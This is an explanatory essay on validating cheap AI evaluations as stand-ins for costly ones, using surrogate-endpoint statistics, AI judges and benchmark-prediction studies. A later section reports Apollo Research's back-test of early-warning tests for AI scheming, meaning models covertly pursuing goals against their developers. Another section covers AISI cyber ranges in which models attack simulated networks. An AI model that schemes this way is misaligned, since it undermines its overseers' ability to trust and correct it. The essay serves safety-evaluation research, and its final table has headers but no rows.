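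The costly test can also be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues propose designing trials with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and at most a 5 percent risk of missing the smallest effect that matters. Behavioural researchers commonly accept a 20 percent risk of missing one, so the proposal is a clear improvement. But it sets the two risks equal, even though they say safety research should put avoiding misses first. They go further towards avoiding misses when they ask researchers to report results both before and after any correction for testing many hypotheses, because strict corrections can hide a real risk.

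These probabilities depend on the new model following the old pattern. The tool from the worked example would give a model that scored 55 an expected uplift ratio of 2.36, and a developer who relied on the prediction interval would clear it as almost certainly safe.

### What has to stay the same

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice asked when a surrogate endpoint can replace the true one. Some of his colleagues were content with a close correlation. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a much stricter condition: once researchers know the surrogate result, knowing which treatment a patient received must not improve their prediction of the true outcome. For AI evaluations, the condition would be:

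P(costly result | cheap score, system design) = P(costly result | cheap score)

The vertical bar means "given". For the equation to hold, two systems with the same cheap score must have the same probability of each result in the costly test, even if their designs differ. The surrogate, here the cheap score, must also have some power to predict the true outcome. Otherwise, a meaningless number would satisfy the equation whenever the treatments had no effect on that outcome.

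The new tool violates the condition because two models that both score 45 have expected uplift ratios of 1.56 without the tool and 2.16 with it. The problem remains even if the exam measures part of the tool's benefit. If the tool raised the exam score from 45 to 55, the line would predict an increase of 0.2 in the ratio, but the true increase would be 0.6. The result would still be 2.16, above the interval's upper limit of 2.00 at a score of 55.

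Prentice's definition makes a surrogate valid only for particular comparisons. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol, since they protect the heart in a different way. Similarly, an exam might be adequate for comparing two chatbots that differ in what they know, but useless for comparing a chatbot with an agent that can operate laboratory software.

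A treatment can improve the surrogate while making the true outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that suppressed irregular heart rhythms. Patients with such rhythms were more likely to die of heart disease, so the drug was approved. Later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) distinguish correlation across patients from correlation across trials, which are easy to confuse. They describe 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Patients with no detectable tumour left after the drugs had less than half the rate of later events, such as relapse or death. But treatments that cleared more tumours did not reliably reduce those events. Across trials, the R-squared between a treatment's effect on tumour clearance and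 its effect on later events was only 0.03.

AI evaluators could make the same mistake. In a human trial, they might find that participants who received more accurate advice were more likely to succeed. But this correlation is among participants, and perhaps arises because the more skilled ones also asked better questions. For a calibration, evaluators need to know whether models that give more accurate advice produce more uplift, which requires trials of several models.

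Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a correlation among patients may not hold for treatments, and each has a counterpart in AI. First, the treatment may act on the outcome directly, as the new tool does. Second, something else may drive both measurements. In AI, newer models tend to have both higher exam scores and better harnesses, so scores and uplift could rise together for years even if exam knowledge contributed little to uplift. Third, doctors may react to the surrogate, for example by giving stronger drugs to patients whose tumours remain. A developer who sees a high biology score may likewise train the model to refuse more requests. If a trial then used the restricted model, the calibration set would pair a high score with a low uplift ratio, and later forecasts for unrestricted models would be too low.

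A relation can also weaken after it has passed a demanding test. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsened was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R-squared of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Patients in the earlier period had few other drugs to try once the disease worsened. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing choice of later treatments may have weakened the relation, even though the measurement had not become less accurate.

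Buyse and colleagues note that Prentice's condition has not led to convincing claims that a surrogate is valid. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that data can satisfy the condition without any causal link, because the underlying model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

Another approach is to ask how a surrogate could mislead. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recounts three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Could the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Could a common cause explain the correlation between surrogate and outcome? Could the treatment change the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome only in another? The third question is the least obvious for AI. A model might gain ten points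 on graduate-level questions but give no better advice on the basic steps where novices keep failing. Its exam score would then overstate the uplift.

The answers are matters of judgement, and statisticians disagree about how much causal knowledge a surrogate requires. Buyse and colleagues accept that a strong correlation across trials can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows the cause, but they warn that it may fail for a drug that works in a new way. This warning supports Vaccaro and colleagues' decision to limit their forecasts to minor versions.

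Weir and Taylor describe a ranking of evidence that puts randomised trials of the same class of treatment first and biological plausibility last. A prerequisite argument like Karnofsky's, which has no data on both tests, would belong near the bottom. Drug approvals don't always rest on strong evidence, though. Weir and Taylor cite a review of American cancer-drug approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019, in which 61 percent had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality.

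### Correcting cheap labels with a few costly ones

Evaluators can avoid relying on old models if they can collect a few costly results on the new one. Prediction-powered inference combines these with a large number of cheap results. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and only a few trustworthy measurements.

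Suppose that a model has given 5,000 answers to biology questions, and that an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, marks 71 percent of them correct. Experts then grade another 200 answers, chosen at random. The judge passes 70 percent of these and the experts pass 60 percent. The judge is too generous by ten points, so the corrected estimate is 71 − 10 = 61 percent. In general:

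corrected average = average cheap label on the large sample − average of (cheap label − costly label) on the small sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second average the rectifier. It removes the judge's bias on average, so evaluators don't need to know whether the judge overrates long answers, answers in its own style, or something else. The small sample still leaves some uncertainty. If the judge's grades differ from the experts' on 40 of the 200 answers, the 95 percent interval is 61 ± 6.2 percent. The experts' grades alone would give 60 ± 6.8 percent.

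The basic version of the method requires the two samples to come from the same distribution. If the experts graded only easy answers, the rectifier would measure the judge's errors only on those answers. For the same reason, evaluators can't use old models' answers as the small sample and a new model's answers as the large one. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of difference between samples, but evaluators would have to know how the new model's answers differ from the old models' answers.

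The method reduces the cost of grading, which is only part of the cost of many evaluations. In an eight-week laboratory trial, for example, someone still has to recruit the participants and run the sessions before there is anything to grade.

The correction usually helps in practice. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a related method, design-based supervised learning, on four datasets of short texts. On average, both methods came closer to a reference result than a small number of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its performance varied more across datasets.

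Researchers can also use formulas from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate in advance how many costly expert labels they need. The paper warns against counting predictions as if they were expert labels, because this makes a study look more powerful than it is. Under these formulas, a study with uninformative predictions needs as many expert labels as one without predictions.

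### The limit on AI judges of stronger models

The saving is smallest when the model being evaluated is as good as or better than the judge, which is also when evaluators need the saving most. Comparing the 200 expert-graded answers from the previous example with 200 answers from a newer model shows why.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts and judge pass the answer | 110 | 145 |
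| Only the judge passes it | 30 | 15 |
| Only the experts pass it | 10 | 25 |
| Neither passes it | 50 | 15 |
| Score from the experts | 60% | 85% |
| Score from the judge | 70% | 80% |
| Agreement between judge and experts | 80% | 80% |

The judge agrees with the experts equally often on both models, but it scores the older one ten points too high and the newer one five points too low, so a real improvement of 25 points looks like 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the assumptions used to correct a judge may not hold equally well for every model, which makes comparisons between models more fragile than a single model's score.

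Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can even reverse a ranking. This happens, for example, when the questions are true-or-false and each model correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

They also show that a high rate of agreement does little to limit a judge's bias. Without further assumptions, a judge that agrees with the truth 85 percent of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. It is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so ranking them with certainty would require agreement above 99 percent on each model.

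Corrected estimates don't have this bias, but they need expert labels. Dorner and colleagues ask how many expert labels a judge can save. They first tune the method to give the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. Without this tuning, the corrected estimate for the newer model in the table would have an interval of about ±6.3 points, wider than the ±4.9 from the expert labels alone.

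Their first result covers right-or-wrong scores and estimators that are correct on average and treat the judge as a black box. Experts must grade a random sample of the answers. Under these conditions, no method can beat the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, and the judge multiplies the value of the expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. For the older model in the table, ρ² is 0.34, so 200 expert labels are worth at most about 300. For the newer model, ρ² is 0.10 and the same 200 labels are worth at most 222. The rate of agreement is 80 percent in both cases and gives no hint of the difference.

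The main theorem also assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under this assumption, ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most double the value of the expert labels, however many answers it grades.

"An AI judge can't save more than half the labels on a stronger model" is therefore only a rough summary. The theorem compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's score on the same task, not the general strength of the two models. On true-or-false questions, the agreement rate equals the judge's own accuracy, so the summary is exact. On other tasks, judging may be much easier than answering, and a weak judge may agree with the experts more often than a strong model succeeds.

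The limit applies when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than someone who passed every answer without reading it. That person would agree with the experts as often as the model is right. The same reasoning holds when successes are rare. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, a judge has to be right more than 95 percent of the time to avoid the limit, since anyone could reach 95 percent by marking every attempt a failure.

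Judges that give a probability instead of a verdict are somewhat more useful. For these, Dorner and colleagues prove the same twofold limit under a similar condition, but only for prediction-powered inference. They also calculate how the limit rises for better judges, from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

The experiments found smaller savings than the theory allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, right-or-wrong judgements gave savings below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the factor was below two for every model when GPT-4 was the judge. Using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B gave a factor slightly above two for a model that was 5 percent less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only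 on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

Dorner and colleagues name several ways around the limit. Evaluators can choose tasks that are easier to check than to do, or train a specialised judge if they have enough data. Sampling separately from each kind of question may help a little, though in the paper's experiments it rarely gained more than a factor of two at the frontier.

Calibrating on earlier models avoids the limit in another way. It reuses the judge's known error on an old model, so it needs no expert labels on the new one. It is cheaper only because it assumes that the error has stayed the same. In the table, evaluators would subtract the old ten-point error from the judge's 80 percent and report 70 percent for a model that the experts scored at 85 percent.

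## Studies that predict costly benchmark scores for held-out models

To check whether a relation learned on old models still holds for new ones, researchers need many models that have taken both the cheap test and the costly one. Too few models have been through trials with human participants so far, but many have taken agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to work through long tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program. These benchmarks are still expensive. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimate that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, costs $1.19 per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about $600 for a full run.

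Several groups have fitted relations between cheap evaluation scores and costly benchmark scores on some models, then tested them on others. The predictions are good when the new model resembles those used for fitting, but can be much worse when it is stronger.

### How PACE predicts agent scores from 100 short questions

Song and colleagues asked whether ordinary exam questions can predict how well a model works as an agent. Their costly tests were SWE-bench Verified and three other agent benchmarks. GAIA consists of research questions that require web browsing and other tools, SWE-bench Multimodal consists of programming tasks that come with screenshots or diagrams, and in SWT-bench the agent must write tests that expose a known bug. The cheap questions came from 19 benchmarks of short tasks, covering skills such as mathematics, planning, following instructions and reading images. Fourteen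 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, took both kinds of test.

The method, called PACE, builds a separate set of 100 questions for each agent benchmark:

1. It rates each of 44,238 candidate questions for relevance, which is the rank correlation between the models' scores on that question and their scores on the agent benchmark.
2. It rates each question again by multiplying its relevance by its leverage, a measure of how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores.
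3. It takes the best questions from both lists until it has 100.
4. It fits a linear regression to the questions from each list and averages the two predictions, with weights tuned on held-out data.

An agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so a model's average depends partly on which tasks it includes. To account for this, Song and colleagues redrew the tasks at random 300 times and fitted the regression to all the resulting averages. Without this step, the average error rises from 3.80 to 4.57 points.

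The PACE paper tested its method by leaving out one of 14 models, using the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the regression, and then predicting the omitted model's score. It repeated this for each model.

| Agent benchmark | Mean absolute error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
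| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. The rank correlation is 1 if the predictions put the models in the right order and 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the actual order.

Running a model on the questions costs less than 1 percent as much as running it on the agent benchmarks. At Song and colleagues' prices, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $1 on the 100 questions for SWT-bench and about $420 on the benchmark itself. This saving applies only to models outside the calibration set.

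With 100 questions and 13 models, a regression can fit almost any set of scores, so a close fit doesn't show that it will predict new models well. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with lasso, a standard method that chooses the questions and fits their weights in one step. Lasso's error was 0.51 points on the models used to fit it, but 5.69 points on models left out. PACE fit the original models less closely, with an error of 2.88 points, but predicted the left-out models better, with an error of 3.80 points.

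Adding questions reduces the average error only a little, from 4.02 points with 25 questions to 3.30 with 400, and the error rises slightly with 500. Song and colleagues suspect that 500 questions are too many for so few models. Adding models would probably reduce the error more than adding questions.

### Would guessing the average do as well?

PACE has its smallest error on SWE-bench Verified, but also its lowest rank correlation, probably for the same reason. If the models all score within a few points of each other, any guess near the average will be close, but the models will be hard to rank.

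A fair comparison would therefore be a constant guess, which gives each left-out model the average score of the other 13. Song and colleagues don't report this, but their figures allow a rough estimate. PACE's predictions for SWE-bench Verified have an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.61 with the actual scores. If both the scores and the prediction errors are roughly normal, the constant guess would be off by at most about

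2.09 / √(1 − 0.61²) × 14/13 ≈ 2.8 points

The square root accounts for the variation that PACE doesn't explain, and the 14/13 accounts for excluding the held-out model from the average. Lasso had almost the same error, 2.82 points, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. So PACE improves on the constant guess by about a quarter at most.

PACE probably does better than this on the other benchmarks. At the heaviest penalty Song and colleagues tried, lasso's predictions had an average rank correlation of zero, which suggests they were close to a constant guess. These predictions had an average error of 7.49 points across the four benchmarks, about twice PACE's.

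A developer choosing which of several models to run through a full agent benchmark could save a lot of money with a method that orders 84 percent of pairs correctly. But to rule out a dangerous capability, a developer needs to know how far a model could exceed its predicted score, which neither an average error nor a rank correlation shows. Song and colleagues report no error bars for their main results.

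### Why image questions predict programming

Of the 100 questions selected to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 test image understanding, although the benchmark's programming tasks contain only text. Most of the 65 are visual puzzles or questions about web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions best distinguish the leading models, whereas most of the 14 models can already answer the direct programming questions.

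PACE may have selected some of its questions by chance. With 13 models and 44,238 candidates, a few dozen questions would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction even if none were related to programming. PACE also ignores the sign of the correlation, so it can select questions on which the better agents do worse. But chance can't explain all of its success, because PACE chooses the questions without using the left-out model.

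General ability is a more likely explanation. More capable models tend to do better at both visual puzzles and programming, so one score predicts the other even if neither skill contributes to the other. Buyse and colleagues warned of such common causes in medicine. If a developer trained a model specifically to read web pages, its predicted SWE-bench score could rise without any improvement in its programming.

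Song and colleagues also warn that anyone who knows the 100 questions could deliberately train a model on them. They suggest changing the questions periodically, keeping them secret until the test, or drawing a new sample each time.

### Why leaving out one model is an easy test

Eleven of the 14 models in Song and colleagues' study have at least one relative from the same developer. When they leave out Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the other 13 models include its successor, Opus 4.6, and when they leave out GPT-5.2, the set still includes GPT-5.2 Codex. Most of the models also fall between the weakest and the strongest, so the regression rarely predicts a score outside the range it was fitted on.

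Song and colleagues did not run a forward-in-time test, in which the relation is fitted on older models and tested only on newer ones. Such a test would be closer to what evaluators face with a new leading model, so the average error of 3.80 points probably understates the error for the next generation.

All 14 models also ran in the same harness, OpenHands. This makes the comparison between models fairer but, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, leaves open whether the relation would hold in a different harness. They also warn that PACE depends on the calibration models being representative of future ones, and that the error may grow if a new model has a substantially different architecture or training paradigm. They recommend refreshing the calibration set periodically, which means running the agent benchmarks in full on some of the new models.

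### What happens when the new models are stronger

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) directly tested how well predictions carry over to stronger models. Its task should be easier than PACE's, because it predicts a model's score on a benchmark from a tenth of that benchmark's own questions. It used seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard with results for 448 models.

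In the ordinary test, they fitted each method on 30 models from across the whole range of scores. In the extrapolation test, they fitted it on 30 models from only the bottom 70 or 50 percent and tested it on the top 30 percent.

| Method | Error, models from the whole range | Error, bottom 70% | Error, bottom 50% | Pairs in the wrong order, bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions with regression (mRMR++) | 1.54 | 7.58 | 10.54 | 24% |
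| Item response model (gp-IRT) | 1.85 | 3.43 | 3.67 | 13% |
| Random questions, plain average | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.12 | 12% |
| Random questions with correction (AIPW) | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.89 | 12% |

The errors are mean absolute errors in points, averaged over the benchmarks. mRMR++, Bowyer and colleagues' own method, selects questions that are informative about the total score and overlap little with each other, then fits a regression that also accounts for pairs of questions. gp-IRT estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability.

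mRMR++ was the most accurate method when the old models covered the whole range. When they came from the bottom half, its error grew almost sevenfold, to more than three times that of the plain average. Every method that relied on patterns among the old models did worse than the plain average, except AIPW. The top models can't simply be harder to score, because the plain average was nearly as accurate on them as on the others.

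Part of the problem is that mRMR++ favours questions of medium difficulty, because these best separate the models it learns from. Two much stronger models may both answer all of these questions correctly, even if one is better than the other, so the questions can't separate them. The regression also pulls its predictions towards the old models' scores. Even in the ordinary test, Bowyer and colleagues found that mRMR++ tended to underestimate the best models' scores and overestimate the worst models' scores. They advise against using the selected questions on models that are much better or worse than the old ones.

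Predictions that are too low for the best models would cause misses in the models that most need the costly test.

A random sample avoids this because it doesn't depend on the old models. It contains hard questions in about the same proportion as the full benchmark, so the new model's score on the sample matches its full score on average, however strong the model is. The only error comes from which questions happen to be drawn.

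### How AIPW uses old models without trusting them

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed using augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) to predict the scores of stronger models. AIPW is closely related to prediction-powered inference.

The new model first answers a random sample of the benchmark's questions. A regression then learns to predict the new model's result on a question from the old models' results on the same question. Evaluators apply this regression to every question in the benchmark and use the predictions to correct the sample average:

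estimate = average score on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample)

Here n is the number of questions in the sample and N the number in the whole benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the new model correctly answers 80 of 100 chosen at random. The regression predicts a score of 78 percent on those 100 questions and 73 percent on the other 900. The sample was apparently a little easier than the rest, so the estimate for the full benchmark is 80 + 0.9 × (73 − 78) = 75.5 percent.

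If the regression is ten points too low for every question, both averages fall by ten and the estimate stays at 75.5. If the old models' results don't help predict the new model's, the regression will give about the same prediction for every question, so the correction will be close to zero and the estimate close to the plain average. The old models' results are used only to correct for a sample that was unusually easy or hard. mRMR++ instead uses them to predict the total score from the selected questions, which makes it vulnerable to the change in how the two are related.

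AIPW had the lowest error in both extrapolation tests, but its lead over the plain average was within the margin of error. It was also considerably less accurate than mRMR++ in the ordinary test. Evaluators therefore have to judge whether a new model is similar enough to the old ones before choosing a method, and they usually can't assume this for a new leading model.

Song and colleagues found that PACE predicted agent benchmark scores as well as running agents on a random sample of the benchmark's own tasks did, for about a hundredth of the cost. But they tested this by leaving out one model at a time, which favours methods that learn from similar models. For a much stronger model, paying about $60 to run 50 random SWE-bench tasks might be the better choice. Using a smaller sample wouldn't help much with an eight-week laboratory trial, which would still take eight weeks with a tenth of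 the participants.

Bowyer and colleagues' extrapolation test may be harder than predicting scores for a typical new release, because it removes every model between the bottom half and the top 30 percent. A new model is often only slightly better than its predecessor. The researchers also left out a whole family of models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and the error of mRMR++ hardly changed. Other models of similar strength were still in the data, so an unfamiliar developer seems to matter much less than an unfamiliar level of ability.

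### BenchPress and the models that are hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. These scores covered 23 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and they built a method called BenchPress to predict the rest. BenchPress can predict a model's missing scores from whichever ones are available, instead of relying on a fixed cheap test.

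BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. It then predicts:

score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The offsets reflect how good the model is on average and how easy the benchmark is. Each model has its own a₁ and a₂, and each benchmark has its own b₁ and b₂. BenchPress fits these values to the known scores, then converts the prediction back into a percentage.

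Two numbers per model are enough because benchmark scores are strongly correlated. In sets of models that had all taken the same benchmarks, two factors explained more than 90 percent of the variation in scores. The larger factor is general ability, which all 133 benchmarks measure to a similar degree. This helps explain why scores on visual puzzles can predict programming scores. The smaller factor separates benchmarks on long documents and coding from those on web research and competition mathematics.

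Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the other half, with a median error of 4.6 points. BenchPress ordered 84 percent of model pairs correctly, and 92 percent of pairs whose scores were at least five points apart. Some of the error comes from the data, because developers and other testers used different prompts and harnesses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the harness alone can shift a score by more than five points.

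GPT-5.5 predicted scores with a median error of 3.5 points when its prompt named the model and the benchmark and included the scores of five similar models. Without the names, the median error was 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's. The names may have let GPT-5.5 draw on the models' general reputations or on scores it had memorised.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress forward in time. For each of 27 models, they fitted it only on models released earlier, gave it a few of the new model's scores and used it to predict the others.

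| Scores revealed | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, ten of its 25 errors are zero. The median is then the third smallest of the 15 real errors, which is much smaller than a typical one. This has little effect when only one score is revealed, so 9.20 points is the most trustworthy figure in the table. The middle figure also understates the error, but by less.

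The error also varies about 40-fold from one model to another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested nine possible reasons and found clear evidence for five. A model was harder to predict if:

- it was not a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before answering;
- its scores were generally low;
- no other model had a very similar pattern of scores;
- few of its own scores were known;
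- the models used for fitting were much older than it was.

They found no clear effect of a model's size or of removing other models by the same developer. This agrees with the small effect that Bowyer and colleagues found when they left out a whole model family.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that high-scoring models are easier to predict, but they kept other strong models in the data and revealed half of the target model's scores. Bowyer and colleagues removed all the strong models before fitting. These differences may explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. Bowyer and colleagues' setup is closer to the position of an evaluator testing a new leading model.

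Zeng and Papailiopoulos could partly identify BenchPress's weak predictions by training a second model to estimate each prediction's risk of error. The estimate is based on how much several prediction methods disagree and how many similar models and benchmarks are in the data. The 20 percent of predictions with the lowest estimated risk had a median error of 1.83 points. Evaluators could accept those predictions and run the actual tests for the rest.

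Predicting scores would save the most work on ordinary models and the least on unusual ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model whose pattern of abilities has no close match in the data. A model trained specially for cyberattacks could be one of these, and its general benchmark scores might be little help in predicting how skilled it is at them.

### When the costly benchmark is wrong

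All these studies treat the full benchmark score as the truth. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that if a benchmark is badly made, BenchPress will predict its flawed scores just as accurately. One of PACE's four targets, SWE-bench Verified, has serious flaws.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in its AI coding benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or 82, had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. Those 82 are about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still lose up to 16 points on them.

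OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that has memorized the original solution might pass even a flawed test, so the benchmark can overstate its programming ability while understating that of a more capable model that solves the problem differently. Either error can easily exceed PACE's average error of 2.09 points on this benchmark.

Song and colleagues could not have discovered this by holding out models, because the scores they were predicting came from the same flawed tests. If a new model learned to solve problems in ways that the tests reject, PACE might correctly predict a low score, but a developer who used that score to rule out a dangerous programming ability would still miss it.

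## Back-tests of early-warning tests for dangerous capabilities

Two organisations have tested the same models for dangerous capabilities with both an early-warning test and a more direct one. An early-warning test measures a skill that a model should need before it becomes dangerous, so that developers have time to prepare. In a back-test, researchers check whether the early-warning test would have flagged the models that the direct test later found dangerous.

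### Apollo Research's back-test on scheming

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the organisation's early-warning tests for scheming with its later direct tests. An AI schemes when it covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, built the early-warning tests in May 2024 and used them for its assessment in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o. It published the direct tests in December 2024.

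The early-warning tests check whether a model can reason about itself and about what other people know. The direct tests put the model in situations where its assigned goal conflicts with what its developers or users want. Each task has easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones. Apollo Research ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models, so the standard error of a success rate is at most five percentage points.

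The researchers then looked for thresholds that would have given warning of dangerous capabilities. With an early-warning threshold of 0.3 and a danger threshold of 0.1, for example, a miss is a model that averages below 0.3 on the early-warning tests but above 0.1 on the direct tests. They tried ten values for each threshold, or 100 pairs per difficulty level.

Some pairs of thresholds produced few misses, but often only because hardly any models counted as dangerous, as when the danger threshold was a scheming score of 0.85. Pairs in which the early-warning threshold is at least as high as the danger threshold are a better check. If the early-warning skills really come first, a model should reach 0.4 on the early-warning tests before it reaches 0.4 on the direct ones, and such pairs should produce no misses, but many of them did. Apollo Research judged the error rates "unacceptably bad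 for high-risk cases".

Fitting a straight line didn't help much, since the R-squared values were low. Even these results overstate how well the early-warning tests predict, because the researchers could see afterwards which difficulty level predicted best. In real use, they would have had to choose one in advance.

The easy versions helped somewhat with prediction, but the hard versions either did not help or were misleading. Success on a hard task often depended on one unexpected insight. In one task, the model had to detect, without any hint, that software was altering its output. Tasks rarely require this check, so even very capable models often scored zero.

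A test can't distinguish between models if most of them score zero. The hard versions also gave their warning too late. If the early-warning skills come first, models should score higher on the early-warning tests than on the direct ones. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. Reasoning about oneself may well be a prerequisite for scheming, as Karnofsky's argument requires, but the hard tests demanded more than that. For example, a model can reason about itself well enough to scheme and still not think to look for a word filter.

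The early-warning scores correlated at 0.82 with an index of general capability from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. The direct tests correlated with the index at 0.41, which was not statistically significant. If general ability were all that the two sets of tests shared, the correlation between them would be about 0.82 × 0.41 = 0.34, an R-squared of 0.11. In that case, a developer could have predicted scheming slightly better from the general index alone, with an R-squared of 0.17, than from the early-warning tests designed to predict it.

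Apollo Research warns against drawing broad conclusions from so few tests. It also notes that its direct tests measure inclination as well as ability, because a model that can scheme may not be inclined to. This could explain some of the false alarms, in which a model does well on the early-warning tests but doesn't scheme in the direct ones. It doesn't explain the misses well, since a model that schemes successfully must be able to scheme.

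### When a direct test isn't available

Apollo Research recommends that evaluators try to measure a dangerous capability directly before they build an early-warning test for it. But early-warning tests exist because direct ones may be impossible or, like the eight-week biology trial, too slow. A direct test may also give no advance notice. If every model scores zero until one succeeds, evaluators can't tell from the zeros how close the next model is to succeeding.

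Apollo Research accepts that direct measurement isn't always possible, but its own direct tests were automated and quick enough to run 100 times on each of 22 models. Once such a test exists, there is little reason to rely on an early-warning test that costs about the same. The case for early-warning tests is strongest for dangers such as help with biological weapons, where the direct test will probably remain slow and there are still too few results to back-test an early-warning test.

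### The proxy-task step in a cyber safety case

In cybersecurity, evaluators can run fairly direct tests on any model, but experts need months to build them, so developers often rely on short tasks instead. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind this practice. Its template is for developers who want to argue that a model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable cyber risk.

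The developer starts with a specific danger. In the paper's example, the model enables someone with technical skills but little security experience to attack critical national infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then replaces this broad ability with proxy tasks concrete enough to test. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a target and find a hidden string of text. These are easy to grade because the model either finds the string or doesn't.

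Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the broader ability. But the argument holds only if a model's failure on the proxy tasks implies that the danger is of no concern, and a correlation alone does not establish that.

To justify this step, the developer has to show that the tasks are a strong indicator of what the model could do in a realistic attack, and that the threshold score matches what people at each skill level achieve without the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest experiments and expert estimates as evidence. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on, and that scores on separate tasks may not reflect what a model can do when it combines its skills.

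### From single tasks to a 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results relevant to the second problem. Its "narrow" tasks each test a specific skill, such as breaking into a website or figuring out how a program works from its compiled code. According to AISI's first trends report, models began to complete expert-level tasks in 2025, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023.

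By then, AISI was already building more realistic tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that capture-the-flag tasks lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented defenders who monitor a network. A range called The Last Ones takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a model can receive partial credit.

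The Last Ones is costly to build but not especially costly to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. The narrow tasks in the report's cost comparison came to about $15 each for the same model. If the other narrow tasks cost about the same, ten attempts at the range would cost no more than going through all 70 narrow tasks.

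The table shows models for which AISI has reported on both tests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
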